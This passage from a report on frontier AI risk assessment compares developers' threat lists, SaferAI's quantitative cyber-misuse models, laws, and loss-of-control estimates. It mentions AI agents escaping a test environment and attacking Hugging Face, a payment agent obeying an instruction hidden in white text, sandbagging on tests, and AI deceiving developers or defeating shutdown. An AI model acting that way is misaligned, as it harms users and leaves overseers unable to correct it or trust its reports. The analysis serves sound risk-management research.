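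Incidents most affect how a company assesses threats it has underestimated. The NRC counts a sequence as credible if it has occurred at any fuel-cycle plant. None of the four developers' selection criteria contains a rule as simple as this. OpenAI added monitoring after July 2026, which shows that a company can react to an incident without such a rule, but outsiders could hold a company to a written one.

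Developers sometimes treat missing evidence as a reason for caution. OpenAI says in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a policy on its legal obligations, that it has classified models as above a threshold without direct evidence because it could not rule this out. It did much the same with Astra. On 7 August 2026, it decided that the model might have reached the Critical level and began extra monitoring, more than three weeks before it confirmed the rating. This caution applies to a model's capabilities within a tracked category but not to the choice of categories, where a lack of good tests can keep a threat off the tracked list.

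### SaferAI's assessment

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) compares twelve companies' frameworks with risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Stelling, Murray and their colleagues at SaferAI, a non-profit that studies AI risk management, scored each framework on 65 weighted criteria and published a quotation and their reasoning for each score.

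Anthropic scored highest overall, at 34 per cent, and Cohere scored lowest, at 8 per cent. The median was 18 per cent. A company that adopted all the best practices found among the twelve would have scored 54 per cent.

| Part of risk management | Median score | Score if a company adopted every best practice |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
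| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |

Risk modelling belongs to the first part. Stelling and colleagues expect a company to classify the known risks, search for unknown ones and model how each could turn into harm. They also want the risk models to support the thresholds. A company would state how much risk it will accept, then use its risk models to show that a given set of safeguards keeps an AI model of a given capability below that level. Every company scored below 25 per cent on defining the risk it would accept, and several used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a condition that anyone could check.

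Most companies scored close to zero on looking for unknown risks. Their frameworks concentrate on categories fixed in advance, such as biological weapons and cyberattacks, and describe no process for finding others. A threat model written within one of these categories can show how the expected harm would happen, but it is unlikely to show that the category is the wrong one. For this reason, FERC has teams assessing dams set aside earlier lists of failure modes while they brainstorm.

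OpenAI's text doesn't make clear whether the company develops a threat model before or after it decides to track a category. It requires a plausible threat model before tracking a category, but it also says that OpenAI develops a threat model for each category it tracks. These statements are compatible if the first threat model is a sketch and the second is a full analysis. In that case, the sketch determines which categories get the full analysis, just as a short note can determine whether a failure mode is analysed further in the Bureau of Reclamation's early screening. In May 2026, Anthropic rewrote its threshold for new chemical and biological weapons so that it would "better track the threat model of concern" (Anthropic, 2026), but kept the category itself the same.

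The scores measure what companies promise in writing, so a company could score well while ignoring its own policy, and one with good unwritten practices would score badly. The criteria come from a framework by Siméon Campos and colleagues, and Campos also helped do the scoring. Another group with a different idea of good risk management might rank the companies differently. Anthropic has rewritten its policy since the assessment, so its score describes an older document.

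### The case for a short list

Developers have reasons for keeping their lists short. OpenAI says it sets a high bar for severity so that the worst risks get attention in proportion to their size. Anthropic wants to keep its policy focused on its most central measures, and it handles other concerns through its usage policy and its research on social effects. Each tracked category also adds recurring work. OpenAI has to test for it at every major release, check the results and maintain safeguards, and it now releases models more often. Tracking twenty categories with superficial tests could protect people less than tracking three with good tests.

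Dam engineers accept a similar argument when they screen failure modes before calculating risks. However, they usually start from a much longer list and keep the rejected candidates in the report, with the reasons for rejecting them. Notur Dam's table of 50 candidates lets a later team reopen any of the 18 that the first team ruled out or called negligible. OpenAI's framework gives reasons for moving nuclear threats and dropping persuasion, but it has no comparable table of every threat the company considered.

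A short list also relies on other policies to cover the threats it leaves out. Leaving persuasion out of the framework may do little harm if OpenAI handles influence operations through monitoring after release. But the framework commits OpenAI to thresholds, reports and internal review, and a threat handled elsewhere may not get the same scrutiny.

### What the laws require

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework for managing "catastrophic risk". The law defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out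 a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

These limits are much lower than OpenAI's. If "thousands" of casualties means at least 2,000, and "hundreds of billions" means at least 200 billion dollars, OpenAI's threshold for severe harm is 40 times as high for casualties and 200 times as high for dollar losses. But the limits apply to a "single incident", so they exclude harm that accumulates over many incidents. If unconnected criminals committed 125,000 thefts of 8,000 dollars each, like the one from the payment agent, the losses would total 1 billion dollars, but no single theft would come near the limit. A team assessing a dam creates the same problem when it splits one failure mode into many small ones and screens each separately.

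New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with a harm threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after agreeing to amendments that brought it close to California's law.

The European Union asks companies to describe more of the chain of events that leads to harm. Its AI Act places duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk", and a company can use the accompanying Code of Practice to show that it complies. Every signatory to the Code must assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. Signatories must also look for other systemic risks. For each risk, they write scenarios and then carry out systemic risk modelling, a structured way of working out how the risk could lead to real harm. The Code treats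 speed and irreversibility as features that contribute to a systemic risk, whereas OpenAI's framework tracks only threats that have at least one of them.

The legal lists have already changed what OpenAI covers. In May 2026, the company published its Frontier Governance Framework (OpenAI, 2026) to meet the Californian and European requirements. It kept the Preparedness Framework as the basis of its own approach, so it now has two lists.

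| Threat | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Tracked | Covered, with three risk tiers |
| Cyberattacks | Tracked | Covered, with three risk tiers |
| AI self-improvement | Tracked | Covered under loss of control |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Research only | Covered, but OpenAI is still developing the threat models |
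| Evading human control | Research only | Covered, with provisional risk tiers |
| Manipulation | Dropped | Covered, without risk tiers so far |

OpenAI is considering manipulation again because the European Code names it, but has not fully analyzed it. The company estimates the probability and severity of the other three groups of risk, while it describes its approach to manipulation as exploratory and still prefers to deal with it by monitoring after release. Even when a regulator requires a company to consider a threat, the company still needs a method for doing so.

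Enforcement in California depends partly on how a company words its framework. Stelling and colleagues note that a developer can be fined up to 1 million dollars for each violation of its framework, but that what counts as a violation remains legally unclear. A company could break a promise to model specified threats by a specified method, but it would be hard to break a statement that it "may consider" further threats "as appropriate".

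### "Foreseeable" and "credible"

A tailings engineer decides whether a failure mode is credible by looking at the material, the water and the slope. Rock can liquefy even if nobody has heard of liquefaction. But a lawyer deciding whether a harm was foreseeable usually looks at what a reasonable developer could have anticipated, so a harm that nobody could have anticipated may not be foreseeable in law, even if the model was always capable of it.

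The list of foreseeable risks can therefore grow as people learn more, even if the technology stays the same. Once a company reports that its agents broke out of a test environment, other developers can hardly call a similar escape unforeseeable. Published incident reports thus carry legal weight that they lack under a purely physical test. This could also tempt developers to search less thoroughly for risks, though courts commonly ask what a company should have known as well as what it did know.

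"Foreseeable" does not set a probability either. California's definition adds "material", which suggests that remote or trivial risks fall outside it, but the law gives no figure such as the NRC's one in a million years. Two developers with similar models could therefore list different threats, as happens among mining companies. When OpenAI accepts a risk, it records the foreseeable conditions under which its reasons would no longer hold. This gives the next reviewer specific conditions to check, and it serves the same purpose as ICMM's rule that operators repeat their assessment after a material change.

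### When a threat becomes an emergency

Emergency planners need a scenario to prepare for, even if they doubt it will happen. The British government's *National Risk Register* uses a "reasonable worst-case scenario", which is the worst plausible version of a risk after highly unlikely variations are excluded. For a flood, this might be the largest that the region could reasonably expect, with some defences failing. This standard limits how severe the scenario can be, unlike the credibility test, which determines whether a failure is listed at all.

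In the 2023 edition of the register, the lowest likelihood band covers everything below 0.2 per cent over the assessment period, which is five years for accidents and natural hazards. For those risks, the threshold is about 1 in 2,500 a year, so planners do not have to decide whether an event happens once in 10,000 years or once in a million years. The edition treats AI mainly as a chronic risk, one that develops over a long time, and does not give it a worst-case scenario of this kind.

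Loss of control over AI is hard to plan for because people disagree about when it has begun. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (2025), a report by the US research institute RAND, found no clear threshold for triggering an emergency response. A dam operator can tie each stage of an evacuation plan to a water level, but an AI agent that ignores an instruction to stop might have a trivial software fault or be at the start of a serious incident, and the two could look the same for the first few minutes.

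*The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), published by Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, grades loss of control by how severe the harm is and how long it persists. A "deviation" causes limited harm, and people can correct it. In "bounded" loss of control, the harm is severe but people can still end it with great effort, while in "strict" loss of control they cannot end it. The scale helps planners match their response to the size of the problem. It is harder to use during an incident, because persistence becomes clear only after people have tried to stop the system.

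OpenAI's trigger for pausing an activity does not depend on knowing how an incident will end. Under monitoring rules the company described in August 2026, a likely breach of a critical security boundary alerts its safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. This puts the burden of proof on those who want to continue, which suits a situation where early signs are ambiguous and a pause does little harm compared with a disaster. The rule covers one company's training runs and tests, and does not specify when the company should alert a government or what the government should do if the pause fails.

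## Risk models that break AI harm into initiating events and steps

The four developers' selection rules leave out how often people would try to cause harm with a model. Some researchers now estimate that frequency, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage it would do. They use event trees and fault trees, as older industries do, but have far fewer accident records, so many of their estimates come from expert judgement.

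SaferAI, the non-profit that scored the developers' frameworks, has published one of the more detailed methods. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, divide the work into six steps:

1. Choose a set of representative scenarios.
2. Break each scenario into quantities that somebody can estimate.
3. Estimate the baseline, which is the risk if attackers get no useful help from AI.
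4. Choose measurements of AI systems, such as test scores, that bear on those quantities.
5. Estimate how each quantity would change if attackers had an AI system with a given score.
6. Combine the estimates into a yearly figure for harm, with its uncertainty.

### The arithmetic of one scenario

For deliberate misuse, SaferAI multiplies four factors:

expected harm per year = number of attackers × attempts per attacker per year × P(an attempt succeeds) × harm per success

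The first two factors give the frequency of the initiating event, an attempted attack. SaferAI estimates them separately because AI could both attract new attackers and let existing ones work faster.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 criminal groups each attempt 4 attacks a year. To succeed, a group has to break into a company's network, take control of its important machines and encrypt the data. These steps have probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, where the second and third assume that the earlier steps worked. Each success costs the victim 2 million dollars.

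100 × 4 = 400 attempts a year

0.5 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.01

400 × 0.01 = 4 successes a year

4 × $2 million = $8 million a year

If AI help doubles the second probability to 0.4, the groups succeed 8 times a year and do 16 million dollars of damage. Doubling either of the other probabilities would have the same effect, but some probabilities can rise further than others. The first can only double, because a probability can't exceed 1, while the third could rise tenfold. SaferAI doesn't assess AI's effect on any step that attackers already complete at least 85 per cent of the time, because even perfect help with such a step would raise the expected harm by less than 18 per cent.

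Several modest changes can together produce a large increase in harm. If AI also brings in 50 more groups, there are 600 attempts a year, 12 successes and 24 million dollars of damage, which is three times the original damage. SaferAI calculates each change's share of such an increase by comparing logarithms. The doubled step accounts for log 2 ÷ log 3, or 63 per cent, and the additional groups account for the other 37 per cent.

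### Nine scenarios out of 560

Murray and colleagues find scenarios by combining lists of attackers, targets and methods of attack. The list of attackers follows a RAND scale from OC1 (amateur attempts by hobbyists) to OC5 (the top-priority operations of the most capable states). The targets come from US and British government lists of critical infrastructure, and the methods come from a study of real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks. The lists give 560 combinations.

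In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) narrowed the possible combinations to nine. They favoured attacks that were common in the past, and removed combinations that seemed unrealistic, that AI would hardly affect or that closely resembled another. They revised the list several times with four cybersecurity experts.

| Attacker | Target and method | Estimated risk with the AI of October 2025 |
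|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Smaller firms: deceptive emails and altered invoices | Higher |
| OC2 | Smaller organisations that hold valuable data: theft and extortion with purchased passwords | Higher |
| OC2 | Firms with money or data: theft of passwords for sale to other criminals | Higher |
| OC3 | Firms with money or data: floods of traffic that disable their services | Higher |
| OC3 | Small firms: ransomware | Higher |
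| OC3 | Large firms: ransomware | Lower |
| OC4 | Small infrastructure sites: sabotage | Higher |
| OC4 | Large infrastructure sites: sabotage | Higher |
| OC5 | Governments, defence and communications: espionage | Lower |

The first scenario is close to the payment agent's fraud, except that the criminals deceive people and not an AI agent.

This selection resembles a credibility test, except that SaferAI also considers whether AI makes a difference to each scenario. A team assessing a dam would keep a serious attack on its list even if AI did not affect it. SaferAI can reasonably drop such an attack because it wants to measure the risk that AI adds, but as a result the risks from its nine scenarios do not add up to the total risk from cybercrime.

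SaferAI sets no numerical threshold for "unrealistic", and the rule can work against the purpose of the exercise. Hobbyists generally can't attack critical infrastructure today, so SaferAI removes that combination, but it would matter a great deal if AI gave hobbyists this ability, as it might. The formula also works poorly in such cases. Murray and colleagues give the example of amateurs attacking the control systems of a uranium-processing plant. If nobody attempts this today, the baseline is zero, and multiplying it still gives zero. An expert would have to estimate the number of attackers without a known figure to adjust.

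The two pairs of scenarios for small and large targets address part of this problem because they test whether AI helps attackers move up to better-defended victims.

### A baseline for ransomware

In its scenario of ransomware attacks on small firms, for example, SaferAI builds the baseline from steps in MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts what attackers do into 14 objectives, such as getting into a network, gaining higher privileges and stealing data. SaferAI includes an objective as a step only if failing to achieve it would stop the attack.

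A step can sometimes succeed in more than one way. For example, an attacker might use a deceptive email, which works 3 times in 10, or a software flaw, which works 2 times in 10 (both figures are invented). If the attacker can try both, and the two are independent, the chance that at least one works is 0.3 + 0.2 − 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.44. If the attacker can try only one, the chance of success is at most 0.3. SaferAI uses a different kind of branch for each case.

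Finer steps are easier to estimate and to match with tests of AI systems, but each added step limits the model to a more specific route. An expert who estimates the chance that a skilled group gets into a network can allow for routes that nobody has written down, while multiplying the probabilities of five narrow steps leaves those routes out. Experts may also picture different mechanisms for the same narrow step, so their combined estimates describe no attack that could happen.

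The baseline has 10 criminal groups of about 10 people, each making 200 attempts a year, of which 6.4 per cent succeed. A success costs the victim about 0.8 million dollars, mostly for recovery. The ransom adds only 165,000 dollars on average, because SaferAI assumes that 30 per cent of victims pay, and that they pay 550,000 dollars each. Altogether:

10 × 200 × 0.064 × $0.8 million ≈ $102 million a year

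Murray and colleagues check whether the criminals' income looks plausible. By their figures, each member of a group brings in about $210,000 a year before costs. If every ransomware criminal earned about that much, ransoms would total $600 million a year worldwide; a published estimate for 2024 is $813 million. The check would catch a large error, but a model with twice as many successes and ransoms half as large would pass it equally well.

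Better data are hard to find because criminals publish little about failed attacks and victims often keep quiet about successful ones. The figures also change quickly. One survey found that the average ransom payment fell from 2 million dollars in 2024 to 1 million in 2025.

A cybersecurity expert reviewed each baseline. To test whether such reviews catch mistakes, Murray and colleagues altered 3 of the 12 probabilities in one model and gave false reasons for the new values. The reviewer objected to all three. This result is encouraging, but the test involved only one reviewer and three numbers. Reviewers who start from a finished model may also accept figures they would not have proposed themselves.

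### Questions for experts and simulated experts

SaferAI links the risk to test scores so that it can reuse the experts' estimates for new AI systems. The experts suppose that a particular test task is the hardest one an AI system can reliably solve. They then estimate, for example, how likely a criminal group with full access to that system would be to break into a small firm's network. They repeat this for about five tasks of increasing difficulty. When a developer later tests a new model, anyone can look up the estimates for the hardest task the model solved.

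The cyber models use two tests, Cybench and BountyBench. Cybench has 40 puzzles of the kind set in hacking competitions, and BountyBench has 40 real software flaws from programmes that pay people to report them. Both tests omit some skills that the scenarios need, including deceiving people, which is central to the first scenario. SaferAI also uses Cybench to estimate ransom size, although it acknowledges that the two probably have little connection.

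SaferAI approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. They worked only on the scenario of ransomware against small firms. Each expert made 50 estimates, covering 10 quantities with 5 tasks for each. For every estimate, they gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lay between those two values. They then discussed their reasons in an online workshop and answered again. The procedure takes weeks or months for a single scenario.

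SaferAI used simulated experts to cover all nine scenarios. It gave the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 five invented professional profiles, such as a specialist who stages mock attacks on large companies, and asked it for estimates under each profile. One human expert then looked for implausible answers.

SaferAI could compare the simulated experts with human experts on the ransomware scenario. The simulated experts' probability estimates were within 6 per cent of the human ones on average and never more than 15 per cent away, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70 per cent lower. The formula multiplies these numbers, so the differences compound, and the human experts' estimate of the increase in total risk was sometimes more than ten times as large. The simulated estimates for the other eight scenarios may therefore also be too low, though a single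 comparison isn't enough to establish this. The five simulated experts are also profiles of one language model and share its blind spots, so their agreement is weak evidence that their estimates are right.

### What AI changed in the estimates

Expected harm with the AI of October 2025 was above the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios, and it rose further for a hypothetical system that could solve every task in both tests. The largest relative increase at the October 2025 level was for amateurs who send deceptive emails. The simulated experts explained that AI could already write personal messages and gather information about the recipients.

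In an earlier pilot by Murray and several of the same researchers, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), experts put one probability of success at 25 per cent without AI and at 40 to 65 per cent with a system that could solve all of Cybench. If nothing else changed, that increase would multiply expected harm by 1.6 to 2.6.

The two decreases need some explanation, because attackers are free not to use AI if it makes them worse. Some of the simulated experts' reasons were about friction, such as an AI tool that misleads the people who rely on it. But Murray and colleagues also found that the simulated experts had often given narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline, which lowers the average by itself. They calculate the average of a quantity, such as damage, as

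average = (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) ÷ 6

Suppose, using invented figures, that the baseline damage is most likely $1 million but could be anywhere from $0.5 million to $20 million, with an average of $4.1 million. If a simulated expert gives the same most likely value but a range of $0.5 million to $2 million, the average is $1.1 million. The risk seems to fall by almost three-quarters, although nobody has claimed that AI makes the attack less harmful. The same effect could make some of the seven increases look too small.

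The totals for ransomware against small firms are very uncertain. With the AI of October 2025, the simulated experts' estimates give a 90 per cent range from about 9 million to 1.7 billion dollars a year, a factor of about 200. The most likely value, 103 million dollars, is not comparable with the baseline of 102 million, because the baseline multiplies best guesses, while 103 million is the peak of a lopsided distribution with a higher average. When Murray and colleagues compare averages, the risk is higher than the baseline.

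None of the four factors explained most of the change across the scenarios. AI mainly attracted more attackers in some scenarios and mainly raised the chance of success in others. The number of attempts per attacker was never the largest contributor, partly because the simulated experts expected more activity to attract the police. Results for larger targets were mixed in the paired scenarios. For ransomware, AI raised the number of attackers targeting small firms but hardly changed the number targeting large ones. For infrastructure, more attackers targeted large sites, but successful attacks increased less there than at small sites.

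Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers, and consider comparisons between scenarios more useful. Even these comparisons need care, because the problem with narrow ranges affects some scenarios more than others. The models also assume that attackers have unrestricted access to the AI system and that defenders do not respond, which makes the risk look higher. Rare, extremely costly attacks probably get too little weight, which makes the risk look lower. Nobody knows which effect is larger. The estimates predate OpenAI's "Critical" rating for Astra by almost a year, so they are of little use for judging the newest models.

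### Bayesian networks and shared causes

The probability of each step depends on what has already happened, as with the spillway gate. A Bayesian network shows these dependencies in a diagram. Each point is an event or a quantity, and arrows run from causes to their effects. The analyst gives the probability of each event for every combination of its direct causes.

Suppose that half of all attackers are skilled and complete each of two steps 5 times in 10, while the rest complete each step 1 time in 10 (again, invented figures). The average chance of success is 0.3 at either step. An analyst who multiplies the averages gets 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. The correct figure is

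(0.5 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.1) ÷ 2 = 0.13

or 44 per cent higher, because the attackers who complete the first step are mostly the skilled ones. A network with "attacker's skill" as a shared cause of both steps gets this right. It can also reason backwards. If an investigator learns that the first step has succeeded, the chance that the attacker is skilled rises from 1 in 2 to 5 in 6.

SaferAI uses a fairly simple network for its last step. Each scenario fixes the type of attacker, the experts estimate each step assuming the previous one has worked, and the AI system's test scores are shared causes of many of the other quantities. The computer repeatedly draws values from the experts' ranges and calculates the total for each draw. Each draw uses only one expert's values, so an expert who is pessimistic about everything produces some very high totals. Mixing different experts' values within a draw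 would remove much of this spread.

The network leaves out some connections. For example, a higher chance of success would probably attract more attackers, but SaferAI treats the two as unrelated. SaferAI also designed the network only to find the overall chance of success, so it cannot be used to infer backwards from one step to another.

Murray and colleagues write that a fuller network should include another shared cause, underperformance in tests. If an AI system scores below its real ability, either because the testers did not try hard enough or because it is deliberately underperforming (sandbagging), the estimates that depend on its scores will all be too low together. They expect this possibility to matter more than any other single quantity in the network.

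### Starting from the system instead of the attacker

Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, object to assessments that cover only commonly cited hazards. In their method, assessors start the search for hazards by systematically going through aspects of the AI system: its capabilities, its knowledge of particular fields, and its affordances, meaning what its surroundings allow it to do. They also consider which parts of society the system could affect.

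They then trace paths forward from an aspect of the system to possible harm, and backward from a harm to the aspects that could contribute to it. This combines the logic of event trees and fault trees. For the payment agent, an assessor might begin with its permission to edit the supplier register. Tracing forward, the assessor might find that the agent could merge two suppliers with similar names and pay the wrong one for months. Tracing backward from "the company can't pay its suppliers", the assessor might find that the register has no backup copy.

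The merged-supplier failure has no attacker, so SaferAI's search, which combines attackers, targets and methods, would not find it. That search is better at finding out who might attack and how often, which an assessor cannot learn from a list of the agent's permissions. Murray and colleagues call the approach of Wisakanto and colleagues systematic but say that the choice of scenarios could be overwhelming. An assessor who finds hundreds of paths still has to choose which to study, and may use something like SaferAI's tests of history and realism.

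Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their selection favours familiar attacks. They defend this for a 12-month period, arguing that new kinds of attack would probably be a small part of the risk in that time. None of the nine scenarios has an AI agent as the attacker, but about seven months after they published the method, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. The incident shows that a year was long enough for a new kind of attacker to appear, though one incident does not prove that such attacks make up a large share of the damage.

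Wisakanto and colleagues also doubt that analysts can estimate the risk of an AI system by analysing its parts, as they do for a power grid. A modern AI model has no separate components with known failure rates, and it may fail in ways its designers never considered. This objection is weaker for SaferAI's cyber models, which break down the attack rather than the AI system. It is stronger for accidents and loss of control, where some of the steps are the system's own behaviour.

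Wisakanto and colleagues ask assessors to place likelihood and severity in broad bands, each covering roughly an order of magnitude, because precise figures are rarely justified. Assessors record their evidence and assumptions, and a workbook combines the results into a report card. The framework calculates likelihood by multiplying three probabilities: that the capability exists, that somebody misuses it if it exists, and that harm follows if it is misused.

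Bands prevent false precision, but they can hide important changes. In the earlier example, AI help raised successful attacks from 4 to 8 a year. A band of 1 to 10 would contain both figures, so the report card would stay the same even though the damage had doubled. SaferAI's method would show the doubling, but its uncertainty range might be far wider than the change.

### A 12.8 per cent chance of losing control

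A preprint from June 2026 estimates a 12.8 per cent probability that humans lose control of advanced AI by 2070, with a 90 per cent interval of 11.3 to 14.4 per cent.

The preprint uses a bow-tie diagram, which joins a fault tree to an event tree. Six threats on the left lead to loss of control in the middle, and six consequences follow on the right. Each threat has two or three safeguards that could stop it, and the consequences have safeguards that might limit them. The probability that a threat leads to loss of control is its starting probability multiplied by the chance that all its safeguards fail. The following table gives the results for the central values in the preprint's appendix.

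| Threat | Starting probability | All safeguards fail | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI improves itself rapidly | 15% | 10.8% | 1.6% |
| AI seeks power and resources | 18% | 11.0% | 2.0% |
| AI deceives its developers about its goals | 20% | 13.5% | 2.7% |
| AI's values become impossible to correct | 12% | 12.4% | 1.5% |
| AI defeats attempts to shut it down | 14% | 15.6% | 2.2% |
| People misuse AI as a weapon | 10% | 24.8% | 2.5% |

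Before rounding, the results add up to 12.4 per cent. The published figure is slightly higher because some of the ranges extend further upwards than downwards.

The six threats come from well-known writing on existential risk, and the preprint doesn't describe selecting them from a longer list. It focuses on loss of control because, of the scenarios in an earlier report for the US State Department, only that one had enough published probabilities. The available data therefore helped determine the preprint's subject, much as OpenAI's rule on measurement helps determine which threats the company tracks.

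The threats also differ in kind. Defeating a shutdown is the failure of a safeguard, so it is a later step in the progression rather than an initiating event. A weapon that obeys the people who misuse it is dangerous, but they have not lost control of it. The calculation adds the six results as if no two threats could occur together, yet an AI system might deceive its developers to gain power and then resist being shut down. The preprint would count that one sequence under three separate threats.

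Many of the inputs rest on weak evidence. For example, the preprint assumes that attempts to contain an AI system fail 50 to 70 per cent of the time. This range comes partly from informal experiments in which one person played an AI and tried to talk another into letting it out. According to the appendix, many of the entries have no source that states the number directly.

The interval is narrow because the simulation draws each of the 23 inputs on the left side of the diagram independently. Each input has a low, a central and a high value. In a typical run, some draws are too high and others too low, so the errors largely cancel. The total would be 4.3 per cent if every input took its lowest value and 30 per cent if every input took its highest. The simulation almost never comes near either extreme, because nearly all of the draws would have to err in the same direction.

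Errors in the 23 inputs could easily move together. If AI turns out to be harder to control than the literature assumes, most of the inputs will be too low. In the preprint's sensitivity test, moving only the six starting probabilities together to their limits gives a range of 8.2 to 17.9 per cent, which extends well beyond the 90 per cent interval.

Some safeguards also apply to more than one threat. Alignment techniques, which are meant to keep an AI system's goals in line with its developers' intentions, protect against three of the threats, but the simulation draws a separate value for each. If those techniques did not work, the risk from all three would rise at once, and the central total would increase from 12.4 to 19.5 per cent. The result leaves out this common-cause failure because the simulation assumes that safeguards are independent.

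The preprint treats its narrow interval as a sign of robustness, but the upper end is only 1.3 times the lower end for an event that has never happened. By comparison, SaferAI's 90 per cent range for one familiar crime spans a factor of 200. The preprint also notes that its result agrees with expert surveys, but this is not independent support because the preprint's inputs come largely from the same surveys and books.

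The preprint also reports an "expected severity" of 1.85 on a scale of 1 to 10, and concludes that safeguards would limit the harm in most cases even after humans had lost control. Its formula does not support this conclusion, because it multiplies severity by the 12.8 per cent chance of losing control. Without that multiplication, the central values give about 14, which is above the top of the scale because the formula adds the scores of all six consequences. The reported figure is low mostly because the estimated chance of losing control is low, so it is a poor guide to how bad a loss of control would be.

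## Whether initiating events for AI systems can be listed in advance

SaferAI started from a list of nine cyber scenarios and the preprint from a list of six threats, so their totals leave out anything not listed. Researchers disagree about whether anyone can write a good enough list for AI.

Some people think analysts can group the initiating events for an AI system into a manageable set, as they do for nuclear plants, especially once the system's purpose and operating environment are decided. Others think the initiating events for a general-purpose system can't be listed in advance, because its uses are open-ended, attackers change their methods, and some failures build up without a distinct start.

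### Lists for cars and medical devices

ISO 21448 (2022), a car safety standard from the International Organization for Standardization, covers driving systems that work as designed but misinterpret what is happening on the road. It uses the term "triggering condition" for a specific condition in a driving scenario that starts a dangerous reaction. For example, low sun might dazzle a camera so that the software does not recognise a pedestrian and the car fails to brake. The low sun is the triggering condition, the camera's weakness in glare is the mechanism, and the failure to brake is part of the progression.

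Engineers who use the standard sort scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether they are known. For the known hazardous scenarios, they improve the system or restrict where it may drive. They search for unknown ones through simulation and test drives, and then have to argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. A manufacturer can therefore meet the standard without claiming that its list of hazardous scenarios is complete.

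ISO 14971 (2019) takes a similar approach to medical devices. The manufacturer writes down what the device is for and how people might foreseeably misuse it, then works out the foreseeable sequences of events that could expose someone to a hazard. For example, a nurse might enter a dose in the wrong unit on an infusion pump, the pump might accept it, and the patient would receive ten times the intended dose. Once the device is on sale, the manufacturer has to collect information about its use and check it for hazards that the analysis missed.

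Both standards suggest that listing initiating events is practical when the system's use is bounded and engineers keep adding to the list. They are weaker evidence about general-purpose AI. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) points out that most AI-specific risk management standards predate general-purpose models and were written for narrow systems.

### Bounding the use before assessing the risk

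Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer, proposed applying these methods to general-purpose models by borrowing the "operational design domain" from automated driving (*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, 2023). An operational design domain describes the conditions in which a system is designed to work properly. A car that drives safely on a motorway in clear weather may not be safe in a city or in snow, so its engineers assess it for motorways in clear weather and do not let it drive outside those conditions.

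Khlaaf argues that assessing a general-purpose model without such a domain is "intractable" because the model has too many possible applications. She compares this with aviation, where regulators certify particular aircraft designs and have no procedure for certifying vehicles in general. She considers it unproductive to insist on evaluating a model for every conceivable task before evaluating it for any one.

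Her domain has five categories: the application, the people involved, the parts of the system through which harm could arise, legally protected characteristics such as age or race, and the assets at stake. Assessors choose an application, go through the other categories and record each hazard on a form that includes a field for the "Trigger Event". In one of her examples, software that looks for skin cancer in photographs has been trained on data that under-represents some groups. The trigger event is somebody using the software on a patient whose skin is not white, and the possible effect is a missed cancer.

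Her categories also show how much work remains after the use is bounded. Counting only the main subcategories, one application has 8 kinds of people, 6 parts of the system, 19 protected characteristics and 7 kinds of asset:

8 × 6 × 19 × 7 = 6,384 combinations

Including Khlaaf's 17 sample applications would raise the number of combinations from 6,384 to 108,528. Most would contain nothing of interest, and a company could exclude many of them at once. A team could patiently work through the original 6,384. But the categories do not limit how many events fit within one combination, so an assessor who has considered every combination may still have missed something. Khlaaf's paper also does not cover how to estimate likelihood, although her risk index depends on it. Her method can therefore help a team find events, but it gives little help in deciding which to drop.

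Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, who work on the safety of critical computer systems, make a similar distinction between specific and general uses in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (2024). They argue that engineers can predict the hazards of a system with a specific function from that function and its surroundings. For a general-purpose model, engineers would have to consider every function anyone might ask of it, in every setting. Restricting the function can also remove hazards. A medical advice system never needs to query its language model about how to make a chemical weapon, so its designers should make such queries impossible.

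Bloomfield and Rushby suggest finding hazards by imagining an incompetent or malicious person in the same job. Microsoft's chatbot Tay learned from the people who talked to it, and within a day of its release some of them had deliberately got it to produce racist messages. Bloomfield and Rushby think Microsoft should have anticipated this. A team assessing the payment agent described earlier might ask how a gullible clerk could be fooled, and would soon think of forged letters. An instruction hidden in white text is harder to think of, since it would not fool a clerk, but a team that had thought of forged letters would at least be looking at the right documents.

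A system can end up outside its written domain. Bloomfield and Rushby say that a car's software has to detect when it has left the permitted conditions, and that engineers need good evidence that this detection works. The domain may also change over time. Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), a report for the UK's nuclear regulator, mostly assumes that an AI system stops learning before a plant uses it. If the system kept learning, somebody would have to show that every possible change in its behaviour was safe, which Adelard considers infeasible in most cases. Even for a system that has stopped learning, Adelard finds hazard analysis "very difficult", because nobody has fully specified what the AI should do and its decisions are hard to inspect. Adelard recommends first analysing the whole system around the AI, including the people who supervise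 it.

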